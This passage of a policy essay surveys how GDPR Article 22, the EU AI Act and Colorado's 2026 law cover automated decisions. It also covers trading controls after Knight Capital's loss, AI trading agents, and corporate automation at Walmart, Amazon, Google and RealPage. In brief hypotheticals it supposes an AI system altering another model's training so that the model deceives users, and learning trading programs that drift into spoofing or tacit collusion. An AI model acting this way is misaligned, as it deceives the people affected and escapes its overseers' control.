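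In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the idea that a credit agency only produces a score and the lender alone makes the decision. According to the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, the agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, provided that a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one if it was not the lender, and the lender would not know how the agency had produced the score.

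Credit agencies as well as lenders now have duties under Article 22, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law and sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where German judges had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

The judgment makes it harder to rely on a nominal human reviewer. The court considered how much weight the score carried, and not only whether a person was involved before the refusal. A European insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case would struggle to argue that its software was only advisory. But someone would first have to prove that the doctors relied on the software.

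In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change.

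The package had separate bills for the GDPR and the AI Act, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two had "diverged sharply". The AI bill became law in July and does not amend the GDPR, so Article 22 still had its original wording in mid-2026.

### The AI Act's list and its duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and toys. The others appear on a list of uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The list has eight areas:

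- biometrics, such as face recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring, health insurance and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Most of these uses lead to a decision about a particular person. An exception is critical infrastructure, which covers software that helps keep road traffic, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe. Hardly anyone outside a control room sees what this software does, so the list includes some hidden decisions.

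*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

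A bank could meet these requirements with one well-trained employee who supervises thousands of automated decisions a day and steps in when something looks wrong. The act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features. *Article 14* requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

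None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready to check compliance.

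The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them (Article 2(3)). The act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on lethal force.

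### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the first version was promoted as the country's first "comprehensive AI law". It aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms and required companies to assess the effects of their systems in advance.

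President Trump criticised Colorado's AI Act by name in a December 2025 executive order and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued. The National Law Review reports that xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement, and the court did so on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement law on 14 May.

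*Senate Bill 26-189*, a new law from the Colorado General Assembly, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a "consequential decision" as one "about a consumer" that affects access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. A business must announce that it uses software in such decisions. If the result is bad for the consumer, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days and, if asked, offer "meaningful human review".

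Colorado's law requires more than a nominal human reviewer. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand what the software did. They must consider the available primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". But the law lets software make the first decision alone. Human review happens only afterward, on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the law does not define.

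Patients like Cigna's would probably gain little from the law, even though it lists both insurance and health care. It exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, from most of its duties except those towards their workers and job applicants. It also treats insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms as already compliant.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and consumers gain no new right to sue. A business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can still be fixed. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed that the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

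The attorney general still has to finish the detailed rules. Under a draft from October, officials would presume that software influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this presumption penalizes accuracy, because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good system.

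Crenshaw is right that a reviewer's agreement with the software proves little by itself. If the software is correct 98% of the time, a conscientious reviewer and one who approves everything will have almost the same record. The draft partly addresses this by letting a business show that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. Regulators will need this kind of evidence more as AI improves.

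The Chamber also wants a delay of at least a year, and says businesses cannot rely on the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" when they plan. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have pushed for stronger rules.

California's new privacy rules start on the same day but apply only where software "substantially" replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). A business can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a human, so adding a reviewer is less likely to exempt a business.

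### Five decisions

The table shows what human involvement each of the three laws requires for one decision that surveys often cover and four that they rarely cover.

| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's software refuses a personal loan | Usually a human on request, if the software decided alone | People able to oversee the system, from December 2027 | A human review on request, where commercially reasonable, from January 2027 |
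| A retailer's software drops a supplier | Nothing, unless the supplier is an individual | Nothing, with a possible exception for freelancers | Nothing |
| A fund's software sells shares | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Military software recommends a target | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| An AI system changes another model's training run | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The loan applicant has the best protection, but none of the laws guarantees that a human will make the original decision. In Europe, the bank can leave the refusal to software only if one of the three exceptions applies, while in Colorado it only has to give the right notices. Under the August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a bank that already sends the refusal notice required by federal law can add the missing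 information to that notice.

The supplier's rights depend on its legal form. A limited company has no rights under Article 22, even if it has three employees and sells everything to one retailer. A self-employed baker who loses the same contract might have them, because the baker is a person and losing most of their income is a significant effect. The AI Act's employment category might also cover some freelancers when software assigns or ends their work. Colorado's category would not, since it requires an employer-employee relationship.

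A share sale rarely involves a decision about a person. The financial uses on the AI Act's list are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Colorado's August draft defined financial services as credit, payments and bank accounts, and did not mention trading. Financial regulators have their own rules for trading algorithms, but those rules are not meant to give people a human to appeal to.

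Of the five decisions, the target recommendation may do the most harm to an individual. Yet the GDPR does not cover military operations, the AI Act excludes them, and they fall outside Colorado's seven areas. The AI Act would require two people to confirm a match from a high-risk face recognition system before a shopping centre could act on it. If an army used the same match to choose a target, the act would not require anyone to confirm it, though other law, including the laws of war, would still bind the army.

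A change to a training run falls outside all three laws because it is not a decision about a particular person, even if millions of people later deal with the model. For example, an AI system at a laboratory might change how the company rewards a new model during training, and so make the model more likely to deceive its users. The AI Act also leaves out research and development before a system reaches the market, and Colorado's law applies only if somebody uses the software in a decision about a consumer.

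### Why the laws stop where they do

One explanation for this pattern is that lawmakers write rules about the decisions people complain about, such as refused loans and lost jobs. If this is the main reason, the law leaves out decisions that the public does not notice, and these may be just as dangerous as the ones it covers.

The Digital Omnibus fits this explanation well. It postponed human oversight of high-risk systems by 16 months, to the end of 2027, but also banned AI tools that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers described an "urgent need" for the ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. Unlike victims of such images, a job applicant rejected by a badly supervised system usually does not know what has happened.

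Complaints about AI do not easily explain Article 22 or the AI Act's infrastructure category. The EU already had a rule similar to Article 22 in its 1995 data protection directive, when few Europeans could have complained that an algorithm had refused them anything. In both cases, lawmakers acted on a harm they could foresee.

Another explanation is that individuals need protection that companies and armies can arrange for themselves. A loan applicant cannot negotiate with a bank about its software, but a large supplier can ask for a contract with a notice period and a named person to call, and an investment fund can test its trading program and limit how much it may sell. On this view, the laws leave out the supplier and the trade because a legal right to a human decision would add cost for little benefit.

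The AI Act gives this explanation some support. Article 7 lists the factors the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list. These factors include whether people depend on the result because they cannot reasonably opt out, and whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system. But the article also counts harm that has already happened, as shown by reports or documented allegations to the authorities, so the drafters evidently had both reasons in mind.

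Colorado's experience suggests that neither explanation is complete. Loan applicants needed protection as much in 2026 as in 2024, and their grievances were no less visible, yet the state weakened its law after a lawsuit, federal hostility and worries about the cost to business changed the politics. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a sponsor described the new law as protecting consumers without being "onerous". Much of the law's effect will now depend on how a few phrases are defined, which trade associations and consumer groups are debating with very few voters paying attention. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this, even though the decisions the law covers concern ordinary consumers.

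The laws probably protect people and not firms because people need the protection more. Which harms lawmakers address first depends more on how visible the harms are than on need. The laws exclude military decisions at least partly because neither the EU nor Colorado has the authority to run an army's operations.

Even when companies and armies can protect themselves, they have little reason to protect everyone else. A fund can limit its own losses and still help cause a crash that hurts people who have never heard of it. An army can make sure that its software serves its commanders, but that does not protect a civilian whom the software wrongly marks as a fighter. An AI laboratory can decide how much human review its research needs, but if it loses control of a powerful system, people who had no part in that decision will share the consequences. The argument that organisations can look after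 themselves therefore justifies excluding contracts between large companies from these laws much better than it justifies excluding military targeting or AI training.

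## Automated trading in financial markets

Software decides how and when to trade most shares in many large markets, and the GDPR, the AI Act and Colorado's law give nobody a right to a human trader. Even so, firms that trade by computer must follow detailed rules, which regulators wrote with little prompting from voters. Automated trading is therefore the best evidence that decisions can be constrained even when the public cannot see them.

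### How software took over

People used to trade shares by shouting across an exchange floor or telephoning a broker. Firms first used computers to replace paper in the back office, then to carry out parts of the trade itself. Many now automate most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body whose members are banks, investors and trading firms.

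Regulators call automated trading "algorithmic trading". Under EU law, the term covers any trade in which a program sets some feature of the order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for how many shares. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays".

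In August 2025, Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, estimated that algorithms did about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares (Finextra's *Australian watchdog reviews rule book amid fears of market meltdown*). The share was about 94% for futures on the main share index but only 46% for futures on three-year government bonds. In India, where small investors do much of the trading, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of ordinary share trades by value in early 2025 (Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025)).

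These percentages overstate how much decision-making people have handed over to programs. If a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares in a company and a program chooses only the timing and size of each purchase, the whole purchase still counts as algorithmic. The figures do not distinguish this case from one in which the program also picks the company.

The surveys discussed earlier did not cover who should place trades, so they do not show how many people would prefer a human trader. Anyone who would has had little occasion to say so, because savers see what their pension fund earned over the year but cannot tell whether a person or a program timed each purchase. Savers may also have gained from automation. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, points out that software that finds the cheapest venue for an order lowers costs for pension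 savers and small investors. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, a saver who pays slightly less per trade has no particular decision to complain about.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong.

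Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. An old SMARS function, Power Peg, had sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which, if run, would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

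In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on SMARS's eight servers, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

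When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

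Knight staff had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

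The engineers then made the problem worse when they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors who traded those stocks in those minutes got a better or worse price because of Knight's error.

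The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to an exchange. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically stop new orders. It also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. This was the SEC's first case under the rule, according to its announcement (SEC 2013).

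The SEC wanted a machine that would cut off the orders, because people cannot read and judge 1,500 trades a second. It did not suggest that a person should have approved the trades. One of its criticisms was that Knight's main monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring".

### Limits, pauses and kill switches

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital failed. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010 and adopted it that November. The flash crash, a more public scare than Knight's failure, happened between those dates, in May.

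In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the fall almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Federal investigators found that a fund manager's program had been selling 75,000 share-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices in the futures market began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

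Exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall, but the fall in May 2010 was not quite large enough to trigger the market-wide ones. Exchanges and the SEC added pauses for individual shares within weeks and later lowered the market-wide thresholds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during the day now normally halts US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

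A circuit breaker acts on the whole market after prices have moved, while the market access rule applies earlier, at the broker. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also guard against duplicate orders and orders whose price or size is plainly wrong. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

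EU rules are more detailed. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages a program sends and the number of times it may repeat a strategy without a person restarting it. ESMA expects these limits to work as "hard blocks", which traders cannot override on their own. Changing one must involve the risk and compliance departments. Firms may also add "soft blocks", which warn traders but let them continue.

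ESMA's guidance also covers the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses. Suppose a client wants 10,000 shares and a program splits the order into 100 child orders of 100 shares each. A limit of 500 shares per order lets all of them through. If the program loops and sends 10,000 child orders, each one still passes, and the firm buys a million shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with what the client asked for.

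EU law requires firms to test a trading program before using it and again after any significant change. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. Each firm must have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel every order that has not yet gone through. A firm that rents its software from another company must be able to stop trading without that company's consent.

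A firm remains subject to these rules even if a trader authorises its orders before they go out. Some firms argue that this authorisation means they do not trade algorithmically, but ESMA rejects the argument because a program has still set the price, timing or quantity. California's privacy rules, by contrast, exempt a business if it involves a qualified person.

### Who asked for the controls

The public played little part in these regulations. The 2010 flash crash made headlines and may have sped up the introduction of circuit breakers, but work on the market access rule had begun before it. ESMA's latest guidance on order limits grew out of a 2024 review of trading firms, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that few people outside finance will remember.

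The SEC's reasons were that a broker's mistake could bankrupt the broker, hurt other traders and destabilise the market. A specialist regulator would have these concerns whether or not anyone preferred a human to make the decisions. Regulators can also see information that the public can't. EU firms must assess their own compliance every year and keep records that supervisors can inspect. In Britain, firms in the wholesale markets reported 170 operational incidents to the financial regulator in 2025, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. Many of those incidents had nothing to do with trading programs, but the public probably heard about very few of the 170.

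Trading partners also monitor one another. A broker that lets a client send orders through its systems is responsible for those orders. In the EU, the broker must apply its own limits to the orders, separate from the client's, and the client may not change the broker's limits. The broker has a financial reason to be strict, because it may have to pay if the client can't.

Firms lose money when their software fails, and unlike public pressure, this constrains them even when nobody outside notices. Knight would have lost its $460 million even if no journalist had heard of it. The loss was nearly 40 times the SEC's penalty, and it gave every other broker a reason to look for old code on its servers.

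Trading decisions that the public does not see can face strong constraints other than public pressure, but the Knight case shows how unreliable those constraints can be. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the market access rule since it took effect, more than a year before the accident. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and judged them adequate without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Its chief executive had signed the annual certificate, but the wording did not certify compliance. Although the SEC oversaw Knight, it brought its case only after the firm's large and public loss.

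The fear of loss did not make Knight careful enough either. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar ones elsewhere.

A firm's fear of loss also protects only its own money. If a program makes steady profits by worsening prices for everyone else, its owner has no reason to switch it off. Regulators have to give the owner a reason, and they can do so only for harms they know how to detect.

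Automated trading is unusually easy to control. Almost every order passes through a broker and an exchange, and either can block it. Prices and quantities are numbers, so a simple program can check them, and a serious error shows up as a loss within minutes. People who oversee other hidden decisions may have no comparable point at which to block them and no similar numbers to check.

### What the controls leave to the software

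A fund might let its program trade bank shares, with limits of $1 million per order and $200 million on the total position. If the program stops buying the shares and starts betting that they will fall, nothing blocks it as long as it stays within those limits, and nobody has to agree with the new view.

The rules do put people in charge at other points. Someone at the firm must authorise a strategy before it goes live, senior managers must approve the yearly assessment, and compliance staff must understand roughly how the programs work. These requirements give people real control over a program with fixed rules, because the person who approves it can know what it will do.

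Approval covers less of a program's later behavior when the program learns from its own trades. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant untested change, and suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a model. A firm that retests will have approved how the model learns and its past results, but not any strategy it adopts later.

The AFM describes two ways trading programs could go wrong without breaching a limit. A program might learn to push up the price of something it is selling by placing buy orders that create a false appearance of demand. This is spoofing, an illegal form of manipulation. Or the programs of competing firms might each learn that cutting prices leads the others to do the same, and settle at prices that cost customers more. This could happen without any agreement between the firms and with every order at a normal size.

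FMSB discusses similar risks in an invented case about two firms whose learning programs set prices for corporate bonds. It recommends a named human owner for each program and separate controls that look for prohibited patterns of behaviour. It is unworried about collusion, arguing that the risk is in principle the same as with two human traders. That is partly right, since people can also learn not to undercut each other. But an investigator can ask a trader to explain a price, whereas FMSB itself expects attempts to explain complex models to reach "practical limits". It advises firms to concentrate on monitoring what the models produce.

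FMSB says that AI mostly supplies forecasts and other inputs to larger trading systems, that no trading system it knows of is fully autonomous, and that human traders can always step in. It did not find generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, placing trades directly in professional markets. FMSB also considers existing rules broadly sufficient, but it speaks for firms that would have to comply with any new ones, so that view deserves some caution. The AFM, which has no such interest, also said in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread".

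The AFM is more concerned about what happens when many systems interact. In April 2025, a false post on X from an account with just over 1,100 followers said that President Trump was considering a pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM thinks trading programs that read the same sources amplified the swing. Each firm could have stayed within its own limits throughout, so the AFM wants tests of how models behave together.

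In a statement accompanying the report, *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), the AFM also discusses groups of AI agents that work together. It says they could improve speed and efficiency but need careful design, and it leaves firms to decide where to use them and how to supervise them. The report goes further on accountability, saying that every agent able to place an order should have a sponsor on record and that any agent it creates should have the same legal status. The sponsor, a person or a company, would answer for the agent's trades, but the AFM does not ask for a human to make them.

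Human review may be the first safeguard that regulators give up as trading gets faster. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June 2026 that it was unrealistic to have a person review each action of a trading agent. The Bank was considering kill switches and circuit breakers instead.

### Agents for small investors

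At about the time FMSB was writing about professional markets, brokers for the general public began letting customers connect AI agents that can buy and sell from their accounts, built on chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Adoni reports that by August 2026 at least 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users had taken an interest in its version. In public contests with real money, most of the leading models lost money and traded too often.

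On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and several colleagues sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading by AI agents. They noted that brokers, in their own disclaimers, called the risk significant and said they did not supervise or audit the agents. They asked who is liable when an agent errs, whether AI developers must register with the SEC, and whether the SEC had required limits on order size or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once. That worry is reasonable, since nine of the ten large brokers and platforms Adoni looked at allow Claude.

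The letter seems to fit the view that demand for legitimacy protects consumers and hardly anyone else. Professional firms had used trading programs for decades, but lawmakers wrote the letter within months of small investors getting their own agents. British regulators also connect oversight with consumers. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority has called for enough human oversight of AI agents to support consumer confidence, according to Carolan, a lawyer at Reed Smith.

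It is weak support, though. Agents of this type reached small investors before they were common in professional trading, so lawmakers worried about the agents would have written about small investors anyway. Three of the signatories are their party's senior members on subcommittees that oversee banks, markets and financial technology, so they are closer to specialist overseers than to angry voters. The lawmakers also do not demand that a person make the trades. They mention approval procedures once, in a list of possible safeguards, and write far more about who is accountable for the result.

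Investors who use a trading agent are also unusual in that they chose to delegate. They connected the agent themselves and can disconnect it, whereas a patient never agreed to let an insurer use software to refuse a claim. Investors may be angry if the agent loses their savings, but they would find it hard to complain that nobody consulted them.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly by mid-August. At that time, Robinhood was telling journalists that "customers are solely responsible" for what their agents do.

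## Purchasing, pricing and operations within and between companies

Brokers and exchanges can block a faulty share order, and financial regulators tell trading firms what limits to set. Most companies face no such checks when they use software to bargain with suppliers, order stock, set prices or run machinery. Walmart, Amazon and Google have each let software make such decisions, with little public argument. Landlords who used shared software to set rents ended up in court, but tenants and prosecutors complained about the rents and hardly at all about the lack of human involvement.

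### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

Walmart buys shopping carts, vehicle services and other supplies from many small firms. Negotiating with them was not worth a buyer's time, according to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article by the head of the supply-chain association ASCM. The software Walmart brought in therefore handled negotiations that its staff had mostly not held.

The software comes from Pactum, which sells automated negotiation. According to Fortune (2021), the buying company first sets its targets, the trade-offs it would accept and the limits the chatbot may not cross. Walmart might, for example, accept a smaller discount in return for an extra month to pay. The chatbot then exchanges offers with a person at the supplier. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* explains that the chatbot can estimate a reasonable price from past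 trends, the cost of materials and what competitors probably pay.

Walmart first tried this in Canada, in a three-month pilot with 89 suppliers and five of its buyers, according to ProCureCon's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations*. The chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got longer to pay its bills. Pactum, the chatbot's vendor, later reported deals with 68% of suppliers and savings of 3%, but those are its figures about its own product.

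More than 80% of the suppliers found the chatbot easy to use, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that nearly three in four preferred it to a person. They could make counteroffers and think about Walmart's terms at their own pace. They may have overstated their satisfaction, because a small firm has good reason to be polite about its largest customer's new system. Many had also never had much chance to bargain with a human at Walmart, so they lost little by dealing with a chatbot.

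Walmart has since let the software decide more. In 2023 it used the chatbot only for smaller equipment contracts. By July 2025 it was using AI to agree restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). Walmart's staff still set the limits, deal with exceptions and negotiate the larger contracts. The shipping company Maersk is more cautious and has a human expert approve each final agreement.

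ASCM itself notes that suppliers could call a chatbot with fixed limits unfair, and an experiment suggests that this worry is reasonable. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), business students and professional negotiators played suppliers against a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms in less time when the researchers told it to be competitive than when they told it to be collaborative. But people facing the competitive version trusted it less, were less satisfied with the result and were less keen to deal with it again. A buyer that cares mainly about this year's prices therefore has a reason to choose the competitive version.

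However, the participants were judging the chatbot's behavior, and a pushy human buyer might have annoyed them just as much. Walmart's suppliers do not appear to have campaigned to bring back human negotiators.

### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's retail managers used to forecast how many of each product customers would buy, decide how many to order, and negotiate prices with brands. Amazon moved these tasks to algorithms under a programme named "Hands off the Wheel", people familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times (2018).

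At first, the managers could easily override the software, for instance when a brand told them about a marketing campaign that would raise demand, according to MHL News' *Amazon's White-Collar Retail Managers Cede Power to the Machines*. As the software proved effective, Amazon discouraged them from making changes, PYMNTS reports. A manager who can override the software but has a good reason not to comes close to being a nominal human reviewer.

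The programme eventually covered the whole retail organisation. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, says that automation now assists with or fully handles forecasting, pricing, purchasing and stock planning. Amazon says its supply-chain software helps forecast demand for more than 400 million products a day and decides how many of each to keep in which warehouse. No plausible number of managers could do that by hand. People still design the pricing strategies and agree them with finance executives, but Amazon's *Retail Pricing Systems* describes the aim as needing "less human input" over time.

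Employees were best placed to object, and at least one did. A former employee whom Kantrowitz calls Tim asked at a meeting whether the staff were "working ourselves out of a job". People laughed, and the presenter eventually conceded that the programme would reduce human involvement. Tim feared retribution and would only tell the story anonymously. The retail team did shrink, as MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar* reported. This may be consistent with Amazon's account that the purpose is to move people to new products, not to cut jobs.

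Tim asked about jobs, not about whether a person should decide how many toasters to buy. Brands had a more direct grievance because they lost a manager who could listen to an explanation and increase an order. Shoppers had almost nothing to notice except whether the product was in stock.

Amazon's pricing has caused more trouble than its ordering. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that a separate pricing program, Project Nessie, had raised prices by predicting when rival shops would follow an increase. The regulator objected that customers paid too much, and would have had the same objection if managers had run the scheme.

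### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres use a lot of electricity to keep their computers cool. Google's operators used to adjust the pumps, chillers and cooling towers using fixed rules. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Following the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%.

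Two years later Google let the software change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that runs every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The system discards actions that it is unsure about or that would break the operators' safety limits, and picks the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use.
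4. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators set the limits and can turn off AI control at any time. When they do, the older rules take over. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reports that the software cut energy use by about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. These figures may not be comparable with the 40% from 2016, but they are not evidence that direct control saved more energy than advice. Packt Hub reports that applying the recommendations had taken operators too much effort and supervision. So Google stopped having people decide on each adjustment mainly because it was tedious, which is probably a common reason for delegation where nobody outside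 the company is asking for a human to decide.

Google published the details, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, celebrated the handover on Twitter. The announcement does not seem to have provoked any demand to put operators back in charge, and it is hard to see why it would have, since no one's loan or medical care depends on the setting of a particular pump. If the software had let the servers overheat, Google would have borne much of the cost, so its interests mostly matched the public's. Software can also check temperature and pressure as easily as it checks the size of a share order.

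### RealPage and the rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Leasing staff and property managers used to set rents based on what they knew of the local market. The software used much better information, because competing landlords supplied it with private data about their own leases.

The U.S. Department of Justice and several states alleged that RealPage's software let landlords avoid competing. A landlord with empty apartments normally cuts the rent, and others nearby have to follow or lose tenants. But a landlord whose software draws on rivals' private data can be more confident that those rivals are holding their rents steady, and so has less reason to cut, even if the landlords never speak to one another. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the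 software also had features that limited rent decreases, and RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

Property managers could reject the rents that RealPage's software recommended, but former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. A law requiring a human to approve each rent would therefore have changed very little.

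Tenants knew their rent but generally not how their landlord had set it. ProPublica reported the method in October 2022, and tenants soon began to sue. The federal government and several states sued in August 2024. The insurers' software was also used for years before reporters described it, but the reporting on rents led to more legal action, probably because large numbers of tenants could already bring a shared claim under antitrust law.

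RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' current private data to set rents, and RealPage must redesign the features that held rents up. ProPublica reports that the company will also stop surveying landlords for such information. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025). RealPage paid no damages and did not admit wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

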